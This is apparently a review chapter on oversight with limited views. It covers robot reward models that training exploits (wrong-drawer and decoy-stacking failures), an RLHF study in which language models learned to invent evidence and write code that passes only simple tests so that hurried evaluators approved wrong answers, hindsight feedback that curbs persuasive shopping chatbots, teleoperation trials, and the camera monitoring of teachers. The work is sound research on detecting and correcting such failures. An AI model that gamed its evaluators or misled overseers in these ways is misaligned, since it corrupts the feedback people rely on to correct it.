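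In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) keep the flawed feedback but label each training example with a description of how reliable its evaluator is. After training, the developers ask for behaviour that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. In one test, a small language model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. Catching an error earned 1 point, while confirming a wrong answer earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was according to the label. The researchers then used a label describing an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all, which the model had not seen in training. False agreement fell to 21.6%, from 47.9% in models trained without labels. Labels in random order did not reduce false agreement, so the model was using their content.

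Three of the nine training runs failed to improve, even though the researchers knew the answer to every sum. The method needs someone to label how unreliable each piece of feedback is, but viewers who don't suspect a screen in front of the camera would label their own judgement as reliable.

For now, an agent's reports are most useful on questions that somebody could check and sometimes does. If guards open the vault on randomly chosen days, and developers train the reporter only on what the guards find, some of the cases will include a theft that the video doesn't show. A reporter that describes the video will score worse on those cases. A reporter that predicts what the guards would find will still score well, but its answer to this question will be right because the guards have looked. This method works for a diamond in a vault, but not for a flaw that no available expert would recognise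 or a plan whose harm would take ten years to appear.

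## Experiments with robots and language models judged on a partial view

Guards who open the vault on random days learn only what happened before those days. Researchers who train an agent in a simulator can check every attempt, because the simulator records the position of every object at every step. They can reward the agent for what a camera shows and then count how often it actually did the job. Luo and colleagues did this with a simulated robot arm in *CriticHack* and repeated the main comparison on a physical one.

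### The wrong drawer

The overseer in this experiment is Robometer, a general-purpose reward model for robots. It receives a written instruction, such as "open the middle drawer", and eight frames from a camera pointed at the scene. It returns the probability that the robot has succeeded by the last frame, and the robot's training uses that number as the reward.

The robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The drawer above it starts partly open. If the robot fails but pulls the upper drawer out by more than 20 millimetres, the attempt counts as a *wrong-object failure*. In most of the other failures, the robot achieves very little.

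Luo and colleagues started with a control program that had learned from demonstrations. In 512 test attempts, it succeeded 17.2% of the time and pulled out the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. Training then took 40 rounds of 126 attempts. Five training runs used Robometer's score as the reward, and five control runs used the true position of the middle drawer. Three more runs used RoboReward-8B, another camera-based reward model. The changes are in percentage points:

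| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True drawer position | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6-point rise in the control runs could easily be due to chance, but wrong-object failures rose by at least 9 points in all five Robometer runs. The task, starting program and training method were the same, so the camera-based reward must have caused the difference.

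The effect carried over to a physical arm, which ran the trained programs without further training. In 120 attempts per group, the arm pulled out the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time with the starting program, 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after training on the true signal. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% after Robometer training and 20.0% after training on the true signal. The 14.2-point difference in wrong-drawer failures between the two kinds of training has a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points, so its direction is much more certain than its size.

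### Why two sensible checks miss it

Before trusting a reward model, developers usually check that it scores successes above failures, and that success rises during training. Robometer passed both checks.

A standard measure for the first check is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Robometer reached 0.850 on the starting program's attempts. But against wrong-object failures alone it reached only 0.539, barely better than a coin toss. The overall figure hides this because 352 of the 424 failures were of the other, easier kind, where Robometer reached 0.914:

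$$\frac{72}{424} \times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424} \times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

The success rate rose because most attempts initially achieved nothing, and training turned some of these into successes and others into wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues traced this in five runs from another starting program, comparing attempts under the same starting conditions before and after training. Of the failures that had not been wrong-object failures, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. A developer who tracks only the success rate would see steady improvement and miss the new wrong-object failures.

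A cruder error is easier to catch. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary vision-language model, a program that interprets images and text, to judge a simulated robot arm's attempts to assemble a nut. The model often reported success when the arm had only picked the nut up. The reward climbed during training, but the arm never completed the task, so one check of the true success rate would have exposed the problem.

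### Predicting which failures will grow

Training methods often penalise a program for moving too far from its starting behaviour. If $\pi_0(\tau)$ is the probability that the starting program produces attempt $\tau$, $r(\tau)$ is the attempt's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best program under that penalty produces $\tau$ with probability

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

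High-scoring attempts become more common and low-scoring ones rarer. When the penalty is strong, a type of failure becomes more common if its average score is higher than that of the attempts it competes with, even if it scores no higher than successful attempts.

For the drawer, the average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. As a simplified example, suppose each attempt receives exactly its group's average score, and $\beta$ is 0.5:

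| Outcome | Share before | Score | Weight $e^{r/\beta}$ | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 3.6 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14% | 0.61 | 3.4 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 1.4 | 47% |

The real runs ended with about 27% successes and 25% wrong-object failures.

The success rate can also fall if wrong-object failures receive the highest scores and the penalty is weak. In a restricted version of the experiment, training could choose only among 24 fixed noise patterns that steer the control program. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

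A stacking task was a harder test of the rule. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube of almost the same red nearby. The starting program chose a cube mainly by its position, so the main alternative to stacking the target was stacking the decoy, rather than failing to stack anything. Robometer also gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions, whether that cube was the target or the decoy.

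When the decoy was in the preferred position, stacking it scored 0.67 on average and stacking the target scored 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted that decoy stacks would increase, and they rose from 20% to 69%. With the cubes swapped, stacking the target scored 0.73 and stacking the decoy scored 0.52, and training eliminated decoy stacks, as predicted. Decoy stacks also disappeared in a third arrangement that mixed in a blue decoy, for which the rule had predicted no increase.

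Developers can use the same calculation as a check before training, by running the starting program, labeling its attempts and comparing the average scores. This took 120 to 512 attempts per study, while a full training run took 5,040. The prediction was right in all nine studies, and in seven of them the researchers made it before training. But developers have to think of the relevant failure in advance, because if they label attempts only as "success" or "failure", they won't see wrong-object failures as a separate group.

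### Correcting the score

The camera had an unobstructed view of the drawers. To find out what Robometer had missed, Luo and colleagues gave it the same frames with different instructions. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle one still scored higher, at 0.75 against 0.60. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, all scores fell to about 0.01 or 0.02. Robometer detected that the task involved opening a drawer but could not identify which drawer the instruction meant. Of the five ways in which behaviour stays hidden, this is the one in which the overseer receives the evidence but misreads it.

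Their repair changes the frames Robometer receives. After an attempt, the simulator returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position and renders the eight frames again. If the robot pulled out the upper drawer, the new frames show it where it started, so the attempt seems to have achieved nothing. The average score of wrong-object failures dropped from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27.

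Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the true signal. In the stacking arrangement where training had previously favored the decoy, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, the wrong-object failure rate was 10.8%, compared with 24.2% after ordinary Robometer training.

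Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre, reduced successes to 25 out of 512. The starting program had nudged another drawer at least that far in 85 of its 88 successes, so nearly all of them earned no reward under the rule.

The repair needs a simulator in which someone can move the objects back, so it can improve training but can't help a person watching a real kitchen through a camera. The repair also removes evidence of side effects. If a robot opened the right drawer but knocked over a vase on the way, the new frames would show the vase standing.

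A few hundred correct labels were also enough to improve training. Luo and colleagues fitted a small classifier to images from the robot's own cameras, using 384 attempts labelled from the simulator's records. Training the other starting program on the classifier's outputs raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. This supports inspecting some attempts fully, although the classifier works for only one task.

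Gumbsch and colleagues kept the reward model and improved its instructions. They started from three to ten expert demonstrations and cut each one off at every point, which produced many examples of unfinished work. A second model then proposed new wordings of the task, and the search kept those that led to fewer errors. The search weighted the share of correctly rejected examples 100 times as heavily as the share of correctly accepted ones. An instruction that always produced "no" would score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, so the researchers repeated the search from several starting points to avoid settling on such an instruction.

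The new instructions improved learning in several simulated tasks, and a physical arm learned to put a lid on a pot from the model's rewards. But expert demonstrations show only the right task, finished or unfinished, so they can teach a reward model not to approve too early but probably not to reject the wrong drawer.

### What more cameras add

Another camera should help more when the first one can't capture the evidence. A cube behind another cube, for example, can look as if it were resting on top. Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyviewMeter*, adapted Robometer to estimate how far a task has progressed, from 0 to 1, and compared one camera with two. The table gives the average error for the group of cameras placed farthest to the side:

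| Task | One camera | Two, estimates averaged | Two, processed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 0.099 | 0.101 | 0.034 |
| Push a cube | 0.163 | 0.111 | 0.043 |
| Stack cubes | 0.135 | 0.143 | 0.045 |
| Insert a peg | 0.112 | 0.076 | 0.031 |

Averaging gives an estimate from a blocked camera as much weight as one from a camera with a clear view. With the original Robometer, estimates from the best camera correlated at 0.788 with the correct progress on the cube-picking task. Averaging them with estimates from the worst camera reduced the correlation to 0.434. Blackwell's theorem assumes a perfect decision maker, and a program that takes a simple average is far from one.

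The jointly processed version also received the camera positions, but they explain only a small part of its advantage. On the cube-picking task, joint processing without the positions already reduced the error to 0.037. On a physical arm the gain was smaller, with the average error falling from 0.103 to 0.081. The recordings from that arm contained only successful demonstrations. Tu and colleagues have not yet tested whether a robot trained on the scores could learn to fool both cameras.

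In *MVR*, a different team from the drawer experiment's (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did train simulated humanoids using several views. A model compared videos of the humanoid with a description of the task, and its judgement supplemented an ordinary numerical reward. Using four viewpoints instead of one raised the final score by 96 to 98 points out of 1,000 on running, sliding and a difficult sitting task. One view was enough for standing.

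Choosing the right camera can matter more than having many. For running, one of the four viewpoints used alone gave an average score of 875, compared with 749 for the mixture. For sitting, the two side views worked best because they showed the distance between the robot and the chair. These comparisons are rough because each setting had only three training runs, and their results varied widely.

An overseer could also choose where to look during an attempt. The closest recent work is *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which judges artificially generated videos of robots. Its program describes 32 frames without knowing the task, so that the instruction doesn't influence the description. It then lists what the task requires, returns to doubtful frames, enlarges parts of them and tracks moving points. It can't move the camera, so anything outside the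 original footage stays hidden.

Li and colleagues' program gives no reward if the task has failed or if the video doesn't show enough to confirm an essential part of it. Without this rule, a sharp video of a robot that moves plausibly but fails completely would still earn 0.3 out of 1 for its appearance and physics. They report fewer mistaken rewards and better benchmark results for three video models. But they developed the program on 180 of their own test videos, so its results on those videos are weak evidence of how it would do on new ones.

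Recent tests of touch sensors mostly concern how the robot controls itself. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026), adding touch data to a robot's inputs raised its successes on one task from 15 to 19 out of 30, a difference that could easily be chance. Touch data seems particularly useful for telling whether a robot has grasped an object or is only hovering near it, but whether it makes a reward model harder to fool is still an open question.

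### Evaluators with too little time

An overseer can have all the evidence but too little time to use it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge a language model's answer to a question about a long story, and let them consult the story. Programmers had ten minutes to judge a piece of code and could run their own tests. The researchers knew the correct answers and compared the models before and after RLHF.

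Evaluators' approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two versions of the reading task and by 14.3 points in programming, while correctness hardly changed. In the reading task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model trained for this task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one trained on general preferences. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence and make consistent arguments for false conclusions.

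In the programming task, training rewarded code that passed the two simplest available tests, to imitate the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The model learned to write code that passed such tests but failed harder ones, and its code became less readable.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the reward models in the reading task never received the story. The language model received only the beginning, which in 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. When the language model couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, training could teach the language model little except how to sound convincing.

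When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and used a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model with the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance. They corrected only the version with general preferences and did not repeat the human study.

The people in the original study did have the story, so the finding that they accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained still holds. But their lack of time can't explain why the model learned to mislead them in the reading task, because the reward model didn't have the story. The reading result is better evidence about missing information than about hurried evaluators. The programming result fits the original explanation better, although the training setup cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions.

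### Feedback after the consequences

Evaluators who rate advice as soon as they see it have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice can influence their guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a shopping chatbot. The customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has three products to choose from. Only the chatbot has the full product details.

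A larger language model played the customers and evaluators during training. In the standard version, it compared two conversations as soon as they ended. In the *hindsight* version, it first simulated the customer's decision and its result, such as a television that turned out not to have 8K resolution, and compared the conversations after that. The researchers measured the true value $U$ to the customer as

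$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product lacks the required feature} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable product}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback in hindsight |
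|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value $U$ | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from decisions to return the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. But customers of the other chatbot would, on average, have been better off buying nothing.

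The method works even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, provided that the chatbot's words can't influence it. A chatbot can persuade a customer that a television has 8K resolution, but it gets no reward for this if the simulator works out the result without using the conversation. Errors in the simulation then make the feedback less accurate without rewarding persuasion.

Shopping is a favourable case because the result is simple and arrives soon after the purchase. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for long chains of cause and effect. Participants also chose from a short list of questions and received prewritten replies, so the chatbot could not adapt its persuasion to them.

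### From cause to frequency

Experiments like these can identify a cause because the researchers know the true outcome and can change the reward without changing anything else. It is much harder to say how often the problem occurs elsewhere. The restricted version of *CriticHack* covered 29 combinations of task, reward model, decoy and training run, and wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of them. With the drawer, these failures increased in all five Robometer runs but in none of the six that used LIV, a reward model that compares the last image with the instruction.

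The 38% average therefore depends on how many combinations of each kind the researchers included. They also designed the tasks to make confusion possible, with a second drawer already partly open and a decoy almost the same colour as the target. A kitchen robot might face such choices often or rarely.

A better estimate would need a sample of the tasks that robots actually do, with someone checking what happened in each. The check before training makes this more practical, because people can label a few hundred videos by hand. On the physical arm, 120 attempts by the starting program were enough to reveal the warning sign. Wrong-object failures scored 0.59 on average, compared with 0.10 for all attempts.

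## Trials of human operators working through video links

A person steering a machine through a camera has to act while the scene is still changing, whereas a reward model scores a robot's attempt after it ends. The operator also sees the scene late and can't feel the machine move. Since the 1960s, researchers have measured how these conditions affect performance, first with mechanical arms and later with cars.

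### Moving and waiting

Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, put a delay between an operator's controls and a remote arm and gave people simple and complex tasks. Without being told to, most of them moved, waited for the result and moved again. This "move and wait" strategy worked well, and it let Ferrell use measurements made without a delay to calculate how long a task would take with one.

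The calculation works because the operator waits once for each movement. If a task takes 20 seconds without delay and needs six separate movements, a three-second round trip adds six waits, or 18 seconds. Operators wait fewer times when they can safely make longer movements between checks, and more times when the work is precise.

People find this strategy so natural that experimenters sometimes have to prevent it. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a later study aimed at remote surgery, people guided a robot arm along a path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. Some began moving and pausing in the early trials, so the researchers imposed a time limit and a pace. Traffic also limits how long a remote driver can wait for the picture, because other road users keep moving.

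### Delay at the wheel

Drivers can't stop after every movement of the wheel, but they can slow down. Neumeier (2023), in *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios*, describes a 2019 study in which 28 people drove a simulated car with no added delay, with 150 milliseconds in each direction, and with 300 milliseconds in each direction. The equipment itself added another 67 milliseconds, so in the slowest condition drivers saw the effect of turning the wheel about two thirds of a second later. The table gives medians:

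| | No added delay | 150 ms each way | 300 ms each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in a slalom between pylons (km/h) | 20.1 | 17.9 | 14.9 |
| Share of the slalom outside the lane | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Speed on a winding road (km/h) | 38.3 | 34.6 | 31.4 |
| Speed while parking (km/h) | 4.3 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Reported workload (higher is worse) | 4.5 | 7.5 | 13.0 |

With the shorter delay, drivers in the slalom stayed in their lane but drove more slowly and turned the wheel further. With the longer delay, they slowed down even more and still left the lane significantly more often. Delay had no significant effect on parking, where they were already driving very slowly.

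A newer study, *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), found weaker effects, probably because its equipment already had a long delay. In the study, 25 people drove a simulated car past hazards such as a rolling box and pedestrians getting off a bus, with 100 or 300 milliseconds of added delay and either a poor or a better video stream. The researchers measured a further 413 milliseconds of delay in the equipment itself, between turning the wheel and seeing the result. Even their best condition was therefore slower than Neumeier's middle one, and their worst had a total delay of about 700 milliseconds.

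Increasing the added delay from 100 to 300 milliseconds made drivers reverse the steering wheel more often, a sign that they were correcting themselves. It did not significantly change their speed. The estimated crash rate was 2.3 times as high, but the 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 7.6, so the results are compatible with either a small decrease or a large increase.

Trautmannsheimer and colleagues consider heart rate their most sensitive measure, but the published figures are inconsistent. Heart rate and the time between beats both rise with delay, although a faster heart rate means less time between beats. Heart rate is also lowest with the shorter delay and the poorer picture, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that poor pictures strain drivers. Their proposal to use pulse to detect overloaded operators needs better evidence.

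A limit such as "300 milliseconds" means little unless it is clear which delays it includes. In a laboratory in Modena, Italy, Cauchi, Solida and colleagues measured 150 to 160 milliseconds between an event in front of a camera and its appearance on the screen (*Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, 2026). The test left out the radio link, which typically adds only 2 to 3 milliseconds with roadside antennas and 18 to 20 with the city's 5G network. Most of the delay came from the camera, the video compression and the display, so faster video equipment would help much more than a faster network. The measurement also excludes the time the driver's commands take to reach the vehicle.

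### Constant and varying delay

Cauchi and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people cope better with a small, steady delay than with one that varies a lot. This is plausible, since a driver can learn how early to turn the wheel only if the delay stays about the same.

Some read Neumeier's study as evidence against this, because driving did not consistently get worse when the one-way delay varied between 0 and 250 milliseconds from one stretch of road to the next. Drivers reported a workload of 10.0, between the scores for the two constant delays.

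But people drove with the varying delay on a different, faster track, at a median of 53 kilometres per hour, and nobody drove that track with a constant delay for comparison. The delay also stayed the same within each stretch, which gave drivers some time to adapt, whereas the delay on a mobile connection can change from moment to moment. A fair test would keep the road and the average delay the same and change only how much the delay varies.

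### Poor pictures and missing sensations

A weak connection can also force the vehicle to compress its video more heavily, which blurs detail. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues, who degraded the picture in steps and measured how quickly people reacted. The two coarsest settings significantly lengthened reaction times. At a milder setting, people felt they were doing worse, although their reaction times had not changed significantly. An operator who finds the picture inadequate may therefore well be right to slow down before any measurement shows a problem.

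In the study by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, picture quality had no reliable effect on crashes. With the better stream and 300 milliseconds of added delay, people drove within 2 kilometres per hour of their speed in the best condition. The researchers could not establish this for the poorer stream. Similar speeds do not show that the driving was equally safe, since a driver who fails to notice a hazard has no reason to slow down.

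Neumeier tried to save bandwidth by keeping important parts of the picture sharp and blurring the rest. One version kept only the lane sharp, while another used an image-recognition program to find other important objects. Raters found the quality sufficient for remote driving. In the second version, however, any object the program overlooks reaches the driver blurred, so the driver is more likely to miss it too.

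Even a perfect picture leaves out sensations that drivers rely on. In *Guiding, not Driving*, Tener and Lanir (2025) list the forces of acceleration, the slope of the road, the feel of the pedals and the sounds around the car. Remote drivers also find it hard to judge speed and depth on a screen. Simulators are poorly suited to studying these losses because a driver in a stationary seat feels none of these forces in any test condition.

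### 183 interventions in Las Vegas

The best road data come from Vay, which runs a car-sharing service with remotely driven cars. In *Learning from Disengagements*, Hans and Adamy (2025) analysed 14,292 kilometres of driving by 25 trainees on public streets in Las Vegas between August 2023 and December 2024. The trainees used a steering wheel and pedals in front of three screens. They heard street noise through headphones, and the wheel simulated some of the resistance of a real one.

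Trainees said aloud what they intended to do, and a safety driver in the car took over if they did something else, broke a traffic rule or created a potentially unsafe situation. The safety driver was a second observer with a direct view of the road, which remote oversight usually lacks. Because the trainees also called out what they saw, Hans and Adamy could often tell whether a trainee had missed something or had seen it and responded badly.

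They classified 183 interventions from video recordings, counting only mistakes by the remote driver:

| Reason for the intervention | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not respond in time to another road user or an obstacle | 69 | 37.7% |
| Was about to leave the lane | 41 | 22.4% |
| Braked too late for a sign or traffic light | 35 | 19.1% |
| Misjudged a light that was turning red | 14 | 7.7% |
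| Other | 24 | 13.1% |

Hans and Adamy call the largest group "impatient", which suggests that some of these drivers moved off too early rather than reacting too late. Two thirds of these cases happened at intersections and junctions. Of the 41 lane departures, 32 were to the left.

Drivers with less than 200 kilometres of remote experience accounted for 27 of the 35 cases of late braking. In 25 of those 27, the driver recognised the sign or light and called it out, but then did not brake adequately. The camera had shown these drivers what they needed to see, but they misjudged when and how hard to brake. In an ordinary car, that judgement depends partly on feeling the car slow down.

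The company's remote drivers reported the same difficulty. Hans and Adamy (2025) surveyed 19 of them for *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, and 11 named braking as the biggest challenge. Some had found their own ways to compensate. One released the accelerator a few metres before it seemed necessary, and another lined up a marker on the screen with the stop line.

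Most of the 183 interventions prevented something minor. Hans and Adamy classed at least 104 as cases where other road users would have had to react, but without an emergency manoeuvre, or where the driver would have committed a lesser offence such as failing to stop at a stop sign. They report one case with a significant chance of minor damage to the car and one with a significant chance of serious damage. Nobody knows how many of the situations would have ended badly, because the safety driver intervened in all of them.

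### How much the trainees learned

The number of interventions per 100 kilometres fell steeply over each driver's first 400 kilometres and then levelled off. For the three largest groups of mistakes, drivers with less than 200 kilometres of experience needed an intervention about every 38 kilometres, compared with about every 290 kilometres for those with 200 to 800 kilometres. Drivers' average speed also rose from 11 to 14 miles per hour, so they did not improve by driving more cautiously.

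Some of the improvement may be due to changes in which trainees were driving. All 25 trainees contributed to the first 200 kilometres, but only 18 to the range from 200 to 500 and 16 to the range from 500 to 800. If the weaker drivers left, the average would have improved even if nobody had learned anything. A separate curve for the 16 who reached the last range would show how much of the improvement this explains. The safety drivers may also have come to trust experienced trainees and waited longer before taking over.

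The trainees drove in favourable conditions, in daylight and dry weather, with a reliable connection and on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Hans works for Vay, and the data come from its own operations. The analysis leaves out interventions caused by technical failures or by other people's mistakes, so it doesn't measure the service's overall failure rate.

The most serious gap is that no matched group drove the same cars on the same streets from the driver's seat. A safety driver would sometimes have intervened with that group too. The cars were electric, and one remote driver said it was easy to forget how quickly such cars accelerate. Without the comparison, it is impossible to tell how many mistakes came from driving remotely and how many from an unfamiliar car or unfamiliar streets.

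Further data from the same company suggest that early practice matters most. Hans, Walter and Adamy (2025), in *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains*, followed 14 drivers over 24,222 kilometres and found that their average pace stopped improving after about 400 kilometres. They also found that drivers who had trained by studying each section of road braked more gently than those who had trained by practising typical situations. But drivers with more than 500 kilometres of experience covered 77% of the first group's distance and only 9% of the second's, so experience alone might explain the difference.

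### Where simulators and roads disagree

In Neumeier's simulator, delay did little harm at parking speed, but in Las Vegas, 61% of the interventions involving other road users or obstacles and 44% of the lane departures happened below 6 miles per hour. A company that relied on the simulator alone might conclude that remote driving is easy at low speed.

The two findings measure different things, though. The simulated car park had no moving traffic, while cars in a city go slowest where they turn and meet other people. Hans and Adamy also don't report how much time the trainees spent at each speed. The trainees averaged only 13 miles per hour, so they must have spent much of their time driving slowly, and the risk per minute may not have been higher at low speed. Driving slowly gives a remote driver more time, but it often coincides with situations that demand more judgement.

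Differences in practice probably also contribute to the disagreement between simulator and road results. Participants in a simulator usually get a short familiarisation drive before the test, whereas the 400 kilometres driven in Las Vegas took roughly 20 hours. Simulator studies therefore observe people who have only just begun to learn the task, and probably underestimate how well a trained operator would perform. However, they can compare delays or displays under identical conditions, which is hard to do on the road.

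### A view from above

An overseer could also use a bird's-eye view drawn from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. *Revisiting Direct Control* (Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki, 2026) reports a field test of such a view. Eighteen people, mostly students, remotely drove a real car-sized vehicle around a course about 40 metres long. They had to park between cones, make a tight turn, steer around obstacles and stop at a line.

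Each person drove the course three times, once with each display, in a balanced order. One display showed only camera images, and another showed only a LiDAR view from above and behind the vehicle. The third, which the researchers call a fusion, placed a front camera image beside a LiDAR view from directly overhead.

| Average result | Cameras | LiDAR | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the course (seconds) | 149 | 168 | 144 |
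| Collisions with obstacles | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Distance from the stop line (cm) | 45 | 28 | 27 |
| Usability (0 to 100, higher is better) | 65 | 51 | 78 |
| Workload (0 to 100, lower is better) | 43 | 48 | 35 |

People rated the combined display significantly more usable than either alternative. They also drove faster and reported less workload with it than with LiDAR alone, but neither advantage over ordinary cameras was statistically significant. Stopping distances suggest that a view from above helps people see where the front of the vehicle is, though the difference in stopping distance was not significant either.

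Kuczma and colleagues conclude that the combined view "maximizes safety margins", but their collision figures don't support this. The number of collisions did not differ significantly between the displays and was slightly higher with the combined view than with cameras. They also removed about 7% of their measurements as outliers, but in a safety study the extreme manoeuvres may be the ones that matter. The operators sat beside the course with a very fast video link, so the test does not show how the display would work with a realistic delay.

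In an online study by Boker and Lanir, 150 people viewed traffic scenes without driving, and a bird's-eye view sometimes made it harder for them to notice important features. Steering through a gap mainly requires knowing distances, but a person judging whether a situation is safe needs to recognise what the objects are. The display that works best for a remote driver may therefore work poorly for an overseer who only watches.

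### One operator, several vehicles

In all of these driving trials, each operator had a single vehicle and watched it continuously. An operator who covers several vehicles has to leave most of them unwatched and wait for one to need help. Simple queueing arithmetic shows how the load grows. Suppose each vehicle needs help once an hour on average, at random times, and helping takes three minutes on average. With $n$ vehicles, the operator is busy for a share $\rho = n \times 3/60$ of the time. If the length of the requests varies in the standard (exponential) way, a vehicle waits on average

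$$3 \times \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \text{ minutes}$$

before the operator is free. The last column gives the wait if helping takes only two minutes:

| Vehicles | Share of time busy | Average wait | Average wait with two-minute requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1 minute | 24 seconds |
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
| 15 | 75% | 9 minutes | 2 minutes |

Tripling the number of vehicles makes the wait nine times as long, so an operator can seem comfortable with ten vehicles and be overwhelmed by fifteen. Saving a minute per request shortens the wait most when the operator is busiest. The formula leaves out fatigue and the mistakes operators make when switching between scenes, both of which would make a heavy load worse.

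Operators spend part of each request working out what is happening. Tener and Lanir note that an operator usually joins without knowing what led the vehicle into its situation. Their proposed interface therefore displays traffic rules and warnings from earlier stretches of road, and lets the operator choose a command such as "Bypass from Left" instead of steering. They tested it with 14 experienced remote operators, using 175 prepared screens covering three situations. Such a prototype can show whether people understand the commands, but its traffic does not keep moving while they think. The test therefore does not establish how long an operator who has just joined needs to understand a live scene, and the table above depends heavily on that time.

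Software could also decide which vehicle the operator looks at. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that receives a compact description of each vehicle's surroundings and planned path. The program writes a short explanation for the operator and scores the urgency of the situation from 0 to 10. A score of 0 means the plan is safe and efficient, 5 means it is safe but inefficient, and 10 means there is immediate danger. Each description takes about 40 kilobytes, compared with 25 megabytes for the raw camera images.

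Peng and colleagues count a score as a failure if it is lower than the score human reviewers approved, or more than two points higher. Their program failed on 12.1% of the test scenes, compared with 13.6% to 16.1% for versions of GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model. Of the 1,982 test scenes, 1,693 use the path that a human driver took, which will usually be safe. If all of those scenes deserved a score between 0 and 2, a program that always answered "2" would fail on at most 14.6% of the test scenes. The overall failure rate is therefore a poor measure of how many dangerous plans the program catches.

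The program also takes an average of 4.4 seconds to respond, during which a car at 35 miles per hour travels about 69 metres. It might help an operator find a car that is stuck or about to make a poor choice at low speed, but it is too slow to help with an imminent collision. Peng and colleagues tested it only on recorded scenes, without human operators, so it is unknown whether it would improve their decisions.

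A more basic problem is that the description contains only what the vehicle's software has detected. If that software misses a pedestrian, the description omits them, and the program may rate the plan as safe. The operator then turns to another vehicle, even though a glance at the camera image might have revealed the pedestrian.

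## Field experiments on workers monitored by camera and phone

People may work differently when they are monitored, whereas a driverless car drives the same way whether or not its remote operator is watching. Economists have run field experiments to measure the difference monitoring makes. They choose by lottery which workers to monitor, so the others show what would have happened without monitoring. In the best of these trials, the researchers also check the work of both groups by other means, such as surprise visits or bank records. Records of robots and software agents in service usually lack both a randomly chosen comparison group and an independent check.

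### Photographs that determine pay

Seva Mandir, a charity in the Indian state of Rajasthan, runs village schools with one teacher each, so a school closes whenever its teacher stays away. In August 2003, visitors found 44% of the teachers absent. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2010) reports an experiment in which the charity gave cameras to 57 randomly chosen schools and left 56 others as they were.

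A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. The camera stamped the date and time on every picture, and a seal over the buttons would have revealed tampering. A day counted only if the two pictures were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. For $d$ days in a month, a teacher earned, in rupees,

$$500 + 50 \times \max(0,\, d - 10)$$

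Teachers in the comparison schools received a flat 1,000 rupees, which a teacher with a camera earned for 20 days.

A separate team visited every school once a month without warning and did not share its findings with the charity. Over 30 months, it found 21% of teachers absent in the camera schools and 42% in the others. In a follow-up that began in September 2006, attendance was 72% in the camera schools and 61% in the others, a gap about half the original size.

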